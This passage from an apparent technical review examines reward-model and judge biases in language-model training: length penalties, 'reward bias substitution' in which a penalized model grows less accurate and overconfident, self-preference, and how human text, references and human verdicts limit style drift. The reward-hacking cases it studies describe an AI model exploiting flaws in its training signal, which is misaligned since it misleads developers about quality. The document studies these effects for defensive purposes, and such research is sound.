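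*One Bias After Another* describes a way to correct length bias in a finished reward model with little computation. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations for long and short correct answers to the same questions, took the difference between the two averages, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its reward. They tested five reward models by having each pick the best of 64 answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers rose for four of the five models. A version built from math answers lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

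All of these controls can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* compared the rewards that models gave to wrong answers to math problems with those they gave to correct answers, which were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model scored padded answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove length bias, penalized length so heavily that they ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often when the correct ones were padded. In the experiment by Bu and colleagues, balancing the preference data by length produced a model whose answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o rated its answers better than the uncorrected model's in 25% of comparisons and worse in 45%.

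### A penalty that made a model less accurate

A control that succeeds at shortening answers can also lead training to exploit a different bias. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was trained with reinforcement learning for 600 steps, using a larger Llama-based reward model from Skywork. The training score was the reward minus λ points per 100 tokens. There were four runs each for λ = 0, 4 and 8, and the trained models were then tested on new questions.

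| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on free-form trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error on trivia | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

With the strongest penalty (λ = 8), the model gave shorter answers, was right less often on trivia and was slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. All of these changes were statistically significant. At λ = 4, accuracy and confidence changed in the same directions, but those changes could have been chance. Without a penalty, accuracy and calibration (how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) stayed about where they had started,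 so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general. There was no clear change in how often the model gave in to a user who questioned its answer.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that, with length penalized, training pushed the model toward confident answers instead of long ones. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and other research has found that reward models favor confident answers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward model rewarded confidence in the trained model's answers. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the added overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. The experiment also used only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Still, it shows that a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty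 a success.

### Has a bias gone, or has it moved?

Developers usually test a length control on a fixed set of answers, checking that the corrected reward no longer rises with length and still ranks good answers above bad ones. This test can't show whether the bias is gone or has been replaced by another, because training makes the model write new answers, and how those answers change depends on the model as well as the reward.

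Suppose two models train with the same reward, which favors both length and confidence. The first model's long answers are long because they hedge, and the second's because they contain examples. If a developer removes the reward for length, the first model hedges less and becomes more confident, while the second gives fewer examples and stays as confident as before. But a test on fixed answers would give the same result for both models, because it uses the same reward and answers.

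In a simplified setting that Lamparth and colleagues analyze, the size of the shift has an exact formula. Features of the answers are normally distributed, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If *w* is the weight on length, removing it changes the trained model's average confidence by

−*w* × *C*/β,

where *C* is the covariance of length and confidence in the starting model's answers and β is how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. With *w* = β = 1 and *C* = −0.3, confidence rises by 0.3 units. With *C* = 0 it doesn't change. The covariance in the test answers may differ from both.

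Their proof uses this dependence by constructing four starting models that share one reward, one correction and one set of test answers. Any test on those answers therefore gives the same result for all four, even a test with access to the true quality of each answer. After training, the first model has improved, the second has improved but picked up a new bias, the third has swapped one bias for another without improving, and the fourth has become worse because the correction went too far. Adding more test answers or more features to the test doesn't help distinguish these outcomes.

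A reanalysis of Huang and colleagues' length correction shows a related failure with real reward models. The method fits a smooth curve of reward against length over all the answers and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 over five reward models. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and there this average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and the four newer reward models now favored shorter answers. On math problems, all five favored longer answers after the correction, and the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. Huang and colleagues got better results in their own tests, where DPO on the corrected rewards raised length-controlled win rates by roughly 7 to 9.5 points.

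Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without adding another:

- Five lowered the quality of the results in at least one setting. For two of these, including the activation method in *One Bias After Another*, that evidence came from the new reanalysis.
- Twelve reported better results but did not measure enough other biases to rule out a new one.
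- Thirteen did not measure the correction's own effect on the quality of what a model writes, or did not separate it from other changes.

None of the 30 measured confidence in the answers the models wrote after training, so a developer can't tell from the published evidence which methods only moved the problem elsewhere. The methods may still work, and the twelve with better results may well be sound.

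A developer can test whether a correction works by comparing new answers produced with and without it. The developer trains briefly with each version of the reward, or uses each to pick the best of many answers, and then measures true quality along with length, confidence, sycophancy and any other suspected bias. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models and reporting how widely the reward scores spread before and after the correction. The spread matters because halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but halves the pressure on the model in training, which could be mistaken for an effect of the correction.

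Even this test can rule out new biases only in the features it measures. It also needs a measure of true quality, which is easy to get for trivia answers but hard for a wedding toast.

### Habits that nobody lists

Length and style controls correct only for the features they include, which rarely cover a favorite metaphor or sentence rhythm. If an answer with a certain metaphor beats an equally good answer of the same length 60% of the time, a length control does not reduce that advantage. In the toy calculation from the first section, the share of answers containing the metaphor still passes 50% in the twelfth round.

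The covariance formula implies that removing a reward for length could slow or speed up the growth of such a habit. As answers get shorter, habits that appear mostly in long answers should become rarer, and those that appear mostly in short answers should become more common. A stock metaphor or a confident closing line takes few words, so a length penalty might make it a relatively efficient way to score well. This is a conjecture, because the trivia experiment did not measure phrasing.

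A model's style as a whole also affects rewards. *One Bias After Another* measured how much more predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model than to nine others, and compared this with the rewards from five reward models. The correlations, some positive and some negative, averaged only about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. These larger correlations correspond to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked the answers. The paper classes this among the biases that resist the simple correction it used for length. A recognizable style consists of many small choices, so there is no single feature to subtract.

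Correcting for a longer list of features helps to some extent. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, test for 12 biases, including length, formatting, confident wording, emotional tone and citations, and train judges to resist them. Automated searches can find features that no one would think to list. One search examined the Skywork reward model used in the length-penalty experiment. It proposed 17 features, and the reward model favored 10 that another language model judged to make answers worse, including triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from officials. Such a search could be repeated after each round of training, but it finds only biases that the other language model doesn't share.

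A list usually covers problems that someone has already noticed, as OpenAI's filter for creature words did. Rewriting answers before judging them has drawbacks, but it doesn't require a list.

### Why control length anyway?

Length is the best-documented part of the problem and the easiest to correct, since counting tokens takes almost no compute. Answers more than doubled in length over two rounds of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding training. On AlpacaEval, asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its win rate by 14.3 points. A single regression that adjusts for length cut that gain to 1.6 points, a reduction of nearly 90%.

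Controlling for length also corrects part of the bias toward formatting, because heavily formatted answers tend to be long. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length to the regression lowered it to 0.031, and the coefficients for headings and bold text also fell by about half or more. Formatting is still worth controlling separately, because *From Lists to Emojis* found that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a model a significant formatting bias.

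In figures collected by Lamparth and colleagues, a 2025 method that adds training pairs designed to separate quality from superficial features raised a Gemma 2 model's length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%, with shorter answers. A similar 2026 method raised a smaller model's rate from 19.0% to 37.2%. Each result comes from a single base model, and length still has some effect on the length-controlled win rate. In one 2025 experiment, the rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length requested in the instructions changed.

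Length had the largest coefficient among the four features that LMSYS included, but a regression can't estimate the effect of features left out of it. These figures therefore don't show that length and formatting make up most of a model's self-reinforcing style. The Arena coefficients also describe the preferences of human voters, which may differ from those of a language model acting as judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) reports that such judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

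A mild penalty is a sensible place to start. In the trivia experiment, λ = 4 shortened answers by 8% without a statistically clear loss of accuracy, while λ = 8 shortened them by 17% and lowered accuracy by 15 points. A developer can raise the penalty in small steps, check accuracy and confidence on newly written answers each time, and stop when either gets worse.

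## Does human-written text in the training mix hold a model's style in place?

Length and style controls affect only the features that someone has listed. Human-written text can affect every feature, because a model trained to imitate it also learns how often people use each phrase, layout and sentence rhythm. If a developer adds such text in every training round, it shifts the model's habits toward human rates, while the judge's bias shifts them away. How far the habits drift depends on the share of human text and the strength of that bias.

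### The toy calculation with human text

In the original toy calculation, each new model copies the winning answers, and a habit that the judge favors eventually takes over. Suppose now that a fraction *h* of each round's training data is human text, in which the habit appears at rate *q*. The habit's share in the next model is

(1 − *h*)(*p* + 2*bp*(1 − *p*)) + *hq*.

The first term comes from the winning answers and the second from the human text. The table shows where the habit settles if the judge picks it 60% of the time (*b* = 0.1) and it appears in 5% of human text.

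| Human share of the training data | Share of answers in which the habit settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 5% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 6% |

The large drop between 10% and 20% has a simple cause. While a habit is rare, the judge multiplies its share by about 1 + 2*b* in each round, and mixing in human text multiplies it by 1 − *h*. The two effects cancel when (1 − *h*)(1 + 2*b*) = 1, which gives

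*h* = 2*b*/(1 + 2*b*).

With *b* = 0.1, this threshold is about 17%. Above it, the human share outweighs the judge's preference, and the habit would die out if people never used it. In this example people use it at a rate of 5%, so it settles somewhat above 5% and stays there as long as the judge favors it.

A stronger bias requires more human text. The threshold is 29% if the judge picks the habit 70% of the time, and 50% if it always does. Choosing among more answers also raises the threshold. With the same 60–40 bias, it is 25% when the judge chooses from four answers and approaches 33% as the number of answers grows.

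The human text has to be present in every round. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding training used human-written examples only at the start, so *h* was zero in the rounds that made the answers longer.

### Repeated training without a judge

Most research on mixing human and synthetic data leaves out the judge and examines whether a model degrades when it trains repeatedly on everything it writes, a problem known as *model collapse*. This is the case *b* = 0 in the toy formula, where any fixed human share, even 1%, eventually brings the habit back to the human rate. At 1%, closing half the gap takes 69 rounds. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a similar point about a simple statistical model, which collapses if synthetic data fully replaces real data but behaves differently if even 1% of the data is real. With a biased judge, however, a 1% human share leaves the habit in 95% of answers.

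Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that repeated training is stable under two main conditions. The first model must be close to the best one its design allows, and that best model must be close to the real data. Each round must also reuse enough of the original real data. Their proof covers mixes in which less than a third of the data is synthetic. Ferbach and colleagues later removed that limit for models that can match the real data closely enough.

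The real data doesn't have to be new in each round, so a fixed set of human text could plausibly keep a model's style stable. But the main proof assumes unlimited samples. With a finite set, Bertrand and colleagues show that the model stays near the best one, within an error that includes a term that halves each time the number of examples quadruples. Their experiments used images. One model stayed stable with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, while another needed more than twice as much real data as synthetic.

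It also matters whether a developer throws old data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing each round's data with adding to it. In linear regression, where they could calculate the result exactly, replacing the data makes the error after *n* rounds proportional to *n*. If the data accumulates, the error is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

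which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool when it first enters, and squaring its effect gives 1/*i*².

The same pattern appeared in small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. The models became worse at predicting held-out stories when new data replaced old data, and stayed level or improved when new data was added to the old. Dataset size alone didn't explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the dataset grew but contained only synthetic stories. These experiments measured prediction error rather than style, and nobody selected the stories.

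Accumulation should also help against a biased judge. Suppose each round adds as many winning answers as there were examples in the original dataset, and a fresh model copies the whole pool. In the toy calculation with *b* = 0.1, a habit that starts at 10% reaches only about 16% after 20 rounds, compared with 85% if each round's winners replace the previous round's. By then the original data is less than 5% of the pool, but the early winners also hold the habit down because they date from before it had grown much. Accumulation never stops the growth, though, and after 20 rounds each new model has to train on 21 times as much data as in the original dataset.

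### When a judge selects the synthetic part

Ferbach and colleagues also extended their proof about selection to the case where reference data makes up a fixed share of the training mix in every round. They assume that each model reproduces its training mix exactly and that the first model matches the reference data.

They proved that the model's total drift from the reference data stays below a fixed limit if the reference share is greater than (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of samples the chooser picks from. The reference share must therefore be more than half for pairs of answers and more than three-quarters for sets of four. These shares are much higher than the toy threshold of 17% because the proof allows for a chooser with any strength of preference. If the judge always picks the habit, the toy formula also gives a threshold of one half. A developer who has measured the judge's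 bias and found it mild could therefore use much less human text than the proof requires, at least against that one habit.

The proof also shows that even with reference data, selection raises the average appeal of the samples above its starting level, whether the chooser rewards quality or a verbal tic.

One of their image experiments showed unintended drift. They selected images for how confidently a classifier could label them, not for any particular kind of object. When each model trained only on the selected images, some kinds of object became much more common than others. When two-thirds of the data was real, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the classifier's confidence still rose before leveling off.

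The reference data can also come from the first model in the loop. This data takes almost no resources to produce and keeps the style near its starting point, but it also preserves any habits the model already had, which only text from outside the loop can reduce.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an attacker chose which images a model learned from, and a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. This is consistent with the toy formula, in which a stronger push takes more human text to resist, although a judge that favors headings is not an attacker.

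*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes two models that train partly on each other's output. If both keep a large enough share of real data, the pair settles into a stable state. But selecting more of one model's data according to human preferences can then make that model match those preferences less well, because the selection also changes the other model, whose output the first model trains on. A stable style is therefore not necessarily a good one. The proof assumes a much simpler training problem than a language model's, but the paper's experiments found the same reversal.

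### How much human text do language models need?

The best available figures come from single rounds of training without a judge. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on mixes with up to 50% synthetic data. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% synthetic data and fell by 8% to 15% with more than 30%. Larger models tolerated about twice as much synthetic data as smaller ones.

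That would suggest a human share of around 80%, but the kind of synthetic text matters a lot. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), synthetic rewordings of natural text can substantially improve a model when mixed with natural text, while synthetic textbooks often make it worse even when most of the mix is natural. Rewordings keep much of the original content, which may be why they do less harm. Neither result shows what share of human text would keep a favorite phrase from spreading, since both papers are mainly about performance.

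The theoretical requirements are much stricter. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) looked for a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees the model ends up close to a stable state. Their dataset grows every round with fresh data of both kinds. There is no judge, but the model may sample its answers in a way that makes common outputs even more common.

The required ratio of human to synthetic examples grows with the number of possible outputs, *n*. An earlier analysis implied that the ratio must grow in proportion to *n* for the remaining error to shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. Marchi and colleagues use a measure of distance that works better when there are many possible outputs, and get a ratio that grows slightly faster than *n*^2.5. Ignoring constants, 100 possible outputs would require 100 human examples per synthetic one by the earlier analysis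 and more than 100,000 by theirs.

No developer could meet either requirement for language, because there are far too many possible answers. But these ratios are sufficient, not necessary, and they are so high partly because the guarantee protects even the rarest output. Keeping one common phrase from doubling in frequency is much easier. The result is more useful as a warning that human text may preserve common habits while rare phrases still disappear.

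### Diluting another model's style

The study of preference leakage tested more directly whether human text can dilute a language model's style. To see whether dilution would reduce judges' favoritism toward their own "student" models, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral students on 30,000 examples, of which 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% came from the related judge, GPT-4o or Gemini. The remaining examples were human-written answers from three public collections in one version of the test, and text from various other language models in the other.

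Favoritism rose with the share of the judge's text in the mix, and there was no clear threshold between safe and unsafe mixes. This is consistent with the toy calculation, where the 17% threshold appears only when a judge selects answers over many rounds. A single round of imitation averages the styles in the mix, so each bit of the judge's text adds a little favoritism.

Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion from both versions and don't report an advantage for human text. That makes sense for their question, because either kind of text dilutes the style of GPT-4o or Gemini. The source of the text should matter more for habits that many models share. Suppose other models use a stock metaphor in 40% of their answers and people use it in 5%. With *b* = 0.1 and a 20% share of outside text, the metaphor settles at 59% if the text comes from other models and at 15% if it comes from people.

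When a model grades its own answers, training changes the judge too, so human text might also reduce the judge's bias. Some evidence for this comes from search models, which rank passages by relevance. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) fine-tuned the same search model, Contriever, on human-written passages and on machine-written versions of them. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for human text, the model scored +96.4 after training on the human-written passages and −49.7 after training on the machine-written ones. It is unknown whether a chatbot's preferences as a judge would shift as easily.

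Letting the judge decide which human answers enter the mix would be a mistake. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that the models it trained predicted human answers less well than answers from other models. A judge that scores predictable text higher would tend to reject the human answers that the developer added to counter that bias. The developer can avoid this by adding the human text after the judge has chosen the winners.

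### Always choosing the human answer

The toy formula describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where human answers are simply more examples to imitate. In preference training, a developer can instead make the human answer the chosen side of every pair. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind, known as SPIN. It starts from a model that has already been through SFT and repeats these steps:

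1. The current model answers prompts from the SFT dataset.
2. Each dataset answer becomes the chosen side of a pair, and the model's own answer becomes the rejected side.
3. Training on the pairs, with a formula very similar to that of direct preference optimization (DPO), produces the next model.

SPIN uses no judge, so a judge's preferences can't influence training. It also reverses the setup of the DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues, in which the latest model's answers were always the chosen side and planted traits grew strongly. In SPIN, anything that appears more often in the model's answers than in the dataset becomes less likely, including habits no one has noticed.

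The ideal result of one round is

new probability ∝ old probability × (dataset probability / old probability)^(1/λ),

where λ controls how cautious each step is. If a habit appears in 10% of the model's answers and 5% of the dataset's, and λ = 2, its share falls to 7.1%, 6.0% and 5.5% over three rounds. The push fades as the model approaches the dataset. Chen and colleagues proved that, if the model is capable of matching the dataset's answers exactly, the process comes to rest only when it does. Repeated DPO without restarts is therefore much less worrying here than with a biased judge, because the target stays fixed.

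The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral and 50,000 prompts from a dataset the model had already been trained on. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points and the second 1.3, after which the gains shrank toward zero. Two more passes of ordinary SFT on the full dataset of 200,000 conversations added less than 1%. The model evidently learned something from the contrast between the two answers that it did not learn from further imitation.

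These results show that a fixed reference set can improve a model over several rounds. They don't show that human text restrains its style. The experiment didn't measure style, and the reference answers came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations produced with OpenAI's models, so the target was another chatbot's style.

### What human text holds back

Human text limits good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose a judge rightly prefers answers that include a worked example, and picks them 60% of the time over answers without one. If only 5% of the human answers include a worked example, making 20% of the training mix human text keeps worked examples to about 15% of the model's answers, the same limit it would put on a verbal tic. A developer can avoid this limit only by finding human answers that already have the desired feature.

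The problem grows as models improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits what SPIN can achieve. If the model already writes better answers than those in the dataset, always marking the human answers as chosen teaches it to write worse ones. Even where quality is similar, human answers have their own style. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, they averaged about a third the length of the models' answers and had a more varied vocabulary. Adding them to the training mix would counteract the growth in length seen in self-rewarding training, but it could also make a model too terse.

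The toy formula assumes that the model learns general rates from the human text, such as how often people use a certain metaphor. But a model that sees the same thousand human answers in every round may memorize them instead. It could then reproduce human wording on those prompts and keep its own habits everywhere else, so the human text would influence its style much less than its share of the data suggests. Testing the model on held-out human-written prompts and answers would reveal this, because its predictions would keep improving on the repeated answers but not on the new ones.

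Some of the "human" text in a larger or fresher set may be machine-written. Gerstgrasser and colleagues already used children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as real data, and the paper on SPIN describes its target answers as human even though they came from UltraChat, a machine-written dataset. Contamination quickly weakens the human text's effect on the model's style. In the toy calculation, the habit settles at 45% instead of 15% if half of a 20% human share is really unselected text from the model in training. Text from before chatbots became common avoids this problem, but it contains few examples of the tasks people now give to chatbots.

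## What can a fixed set of human answers and judgments correct in a judge?

Human text in the training mix changes what a model imitates. Human data can also change which answers win by changing the judge's verdicts. A developer can show the judge a human-written answer to the same prompt, or use human verdicts to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. The developer can also keep some human answers and verdicts out of training and use them to check the model after each round.

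### Showing the judge a human answer

Entering the human answer as a competitor works badly, because judges rarely pick it. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models compare human-written summaries with machine-written ones, in both orders, and none chose the human summary often. All the summaries were about 100 words long, so length can't explain the results. Eight of the nine models preferred the machine summary more strongly when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one. But the study didn't ask people to compare the summaries, so some machine summaries may have been better.

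If judges do undervalue human-like writing, they work against any defense that makes a model write more like people. They could rate an answer that still has a machine habit above one that no longer does.

A human answer is more useful as a reference that helps the judge choose between two model answers. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HREF* on 1,752 pairs of answers, each with four human verdicts. The annotators never saw the human-written reference. The table shows how often each judge matched the most common verdict of three annotators.

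| Judge | Without the human answer | With the human answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| Smallest Llama 3.1 model | 58.7% | 56.8% |

The gains from the reference are modest, and the smallest judge got worse, perhaps because it couldn't use the reference well. For Llama 3.1 70B, agreement rose from 64.1% to 70.3% on writing tasks such as poems but fell from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference. With the reference, this judge picked the longer answer only 1.4 percentage points more often than the shorter one.

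Human references also helped the judges more than GPT-4 Turbo references did. The same judges strongly preferred model answers when comparing them directly with human answers, so a judge can evidently benefit from a reference that it would have rejected as an answer.

How much a reference helps also depends on the judge's instructions. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 judges on five datasets with human verdicts. With the researchers' own instructions and no reference, accuracy was 73.7%. Two earlier methods that supplied a reference but little guidance on using it reached 74.0% and 74.8%. Accuracy rose to 79.1% when the instructions told the judge to check facts against the reference and mark down content that went beyond it. GPT-4o wrote most of these references, so the gain is stronger evidence for using good references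 in general than for using human-written ones.

The references also raised the average agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Much of this increase probably came from the judges becoming more accurate. But all the judges saw the same reference, so an unusual reference could pull them all in the same direction, and a panel can't average that out.

### Training with references

Shi and colleagues also used references in self-graded training. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on reference answers. Each model then judged its own new answers using the references, and they trained it on those verdicts with direct preference optimization (DPO). Compared with self-grading without references, this raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references, so the models were moving toward another chatbot's answers. The scores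 also don't show whether the models' own habits grew more slowly.

A developer can drop the judge and reward an answer for resembling the reference. BLEU, an old measure from machine translation, counts how many of an answer's one- to four-word sequences also appear in the reference, and lowers the score if the answer is shorter than the reference. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that BLEU with five references written by language models picked the same winner as Chatbot Arena voters 74.2% of the time, compared with about 77% for two strong reward models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had dismissed such measures as ineffective for open-ended questions.

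They then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. People had written 45.2% of the references in the pool that supplied the training prompts, and language models had written the rest. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 44.6 on four benchmarks after training with BLEU and 45.9 after training with a reward model. Its formatting differed more. It used bold text, headings or similar markup in 71% of its answers after training with BLEU and in 91% after training with the reward model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formatting figures were 62% and 91%.

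Training with BLEU still made one stock opening more common in Qwen2.5. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the 3-billion-parameter model began 52% that way, although the word opened fewer than 1% of the references and was rare in the models before training. After training with the reward model, the most common opening was "Sure!", at 35% for the larger model and 71% for the smaller one. Llama developed neither habit.

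Self-preference can't explain the habit of opening answers with "Certainly!", because BLEU doesn't use a language model. Chang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning amplified a slight tendency from Qwen's original training. BLEU also does little to discourage the habit, since one extra word in a 300-word answer lowers the share of matching words by only about a third of a percent. A reward based on overall similarity can therefore limit heavy formatting but still let a short phrase spread. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the opening word more weight, because it trains the model to predict every word of the reference, including the first.

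### Subtracting the judge's average bias

Human verdicts can show how far a judge's average is off. A developer has the judge score many answers, collects human verdicts on a small random sample, and calculates

corrected average = judge's average on the many + average of (human − judge) on the few.

Suppose a judge prefers a new model's answer to the old model's in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, the judge prefers the new model 62% of the time and people prefer it 54% of the time. The judge overstates the new model's win rate by 8 points on those 400 pairs, so the corrected figure for the 10,000 pairs is 60 − 8 = 52%.

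The precision of this figure depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If *N* is the number of pairs that only the judge scored and *n* is the number with human verdicts, the variance of the corrected average is

Var(judge)/*N* + Var(human − judge)/*n*.

If the judge disagrees with the human verdicts on 10% of pairs, the second variance is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.0936, and the standard error is √(0.24/10,000 + 0.0936/400), or 1.6 points. If it disagrees on 30%, the standard error is 2.8 points. The 400 human verdicts alone have a standard error of 2.5 points, so using a judge that disagrees this often makes the estimate less precise.

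Giving the correction less weight solves this. In the 30% case, the best mix gives a weight of about 39% to the corrected figure (52%) and 61% to the plain human average (54%), for an estimate of 53.2% with a standard error of 2.3 points. With the best weights, adding the judge never makes the estimate less precise than the human verdicts alone, but a developer has to estimate those weights from the data.

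In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the best unbiased method makes each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. When the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed, however many answers it scores. The proof assumes that the developer picks the labeled answers at random.

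High agreement with people doesn't rule out a large bias. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and its judge is right about 90% of the answers. A judge that approved everything would be just as accurate, but it would overrate the model by 10 points and give no information about which answers are wrong. At 90% agreement, the bias can be as large as 10 points in either direction, so a judge could in principle misrank two models whose true scores are almost 20 points apart.

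In the pairwise example, a judge that disagrees with people on only 10% of pairs saves more than half the labels, because 400 human verdicts with the judge are as informative as about 960 without it. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the judge agrees with people on 90% of pairs while the new model wins only 54%. The limit matters most when a model grades its own answers and grading is about as hard as answering. In tests on multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when strong judges graded a much weaker model, and the savings were often far smaller.

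### Correcting individual verdicts

Subtracting an average bias makes a comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't change which answer wins in any training pair. A correction can change the winners only if it differs between kinds of answers.

A developer can estimate a judge's bias toward one feature at a time. Suppose that in pairs where only one answer has headings, the judge picks that answer 70% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. If the judge reports probabilities, the developer can lower its log-odds for the answer with headings by ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.65. This brings the judge's average to roughly 55% and reverses some of its close verdicts. A panel needs outside information, such as these human verdicts, to detect an error that all its members share.

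Labeling randomly chosen pairs is an inefficient way to measure a judge's bias toward a phrase. If the phrase appears in 10% of answers, only 18% of random pairs contain it in exactly one answer, so only 72 of 400 pairs are useful. If the judge and the human labels disagree on 30% of those pairs, the standard error of the estimated bias is about 6 points, too large to detect a 10-point bias reliably. Labeling 400 pairs in which exactly one answer has the phrase reduces the standard error to 2.7 points.

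The correction can also work without a named feature. The method that reduced favoritism toward related models when paraphrasing did not is an example. The table compares it with the other methods Li and colleagues tested, measuring how much more often the judge wrongly preferred the related model's answer than wrongly preferred the other answer.

| Method | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 points |
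| Warning the judge about favoritism | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all verdicts | 20.7 |
| Correction estimated from similar held-out examples | 7.3 |

Applying the same correction to every verdict made the bias worse, perhaps because the judge's bias varies with the kind of prompt. A related method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of correct and false approvals in the estimate and lets those rates vary between groups of answers.

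Li and colleagues tested these corrections only in evaluation. Over repeated rounds of training, the model's answers would change, so a correction estimated on the first round's answers could become inaccurate. The developer would need some new human verdicts in each round.

### A hidden set for checking each round

A developer also needs human data that is not used in training. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* warns that a judge-based test stops being meaningful once systems learn to imitate the judge. Human data similarly loses its value as a check if the model trains on it.

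The private part of HREF has 4,258 prompts with human answers. To keep them hidden, Lyu and colleagues chose a judge they could run on their own machines, because using a commercial one would have meant sending the prompts to an outside company. They also released a public set of 430 prompts that ranks models in almost the same order as the private one (a correlation of 0.98), so developers can use the public set for everyday choices and save the private one for occasional checks.

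Checking scores on the hidden set too many times can mislead a developer even if none of its contents leak. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good training settings and keeps the one with the highest score on that set. If each score has an independent standard error of 2.5 points, the chosen setting will score about 4.7 points above the average by luck alone.

To detect changes in style, the developer can have each round's model answer the hidden prompts and compare its answers with the starting model's and the human ones. Length and formatting are easy to count. A program can also count every short phrase, which would catch a favorite metaphor that nobody thought to list. If a phrase rises from 2% to 4% of answers on 1,000 prompts, the change is about 2.6 standard errors. That is good evidence of a real change if the phrase was chosen in advance, but a search through 10,000 phrases would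 find dozens of equally large changes by chance. The developer should check the suspicious phrases on a second set of prompts.

Some habits, such as sentence rhythm, don't show up as a repeated phrase, but a small classifier can look for them. One such classifier told Li and colleagues' student models apart when the judges could not. A developer could train a classifier to tell the current model's answers from the starting model's and test it on prompts it hasn't seen. If its accuracy rises from 55% to 80% over several rounds, the writing has changed in a recognizable way. People would still have to read the answers to decide whether the change is bad.

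Answer pairs that people have already compared can also show whether the judge's preferences have changed. In self-grading, each round produces a new judge, which can grade these same pairs. If it picks the longer answer more often than the previous judge did, its preferences have shifted, because the answers are the same.

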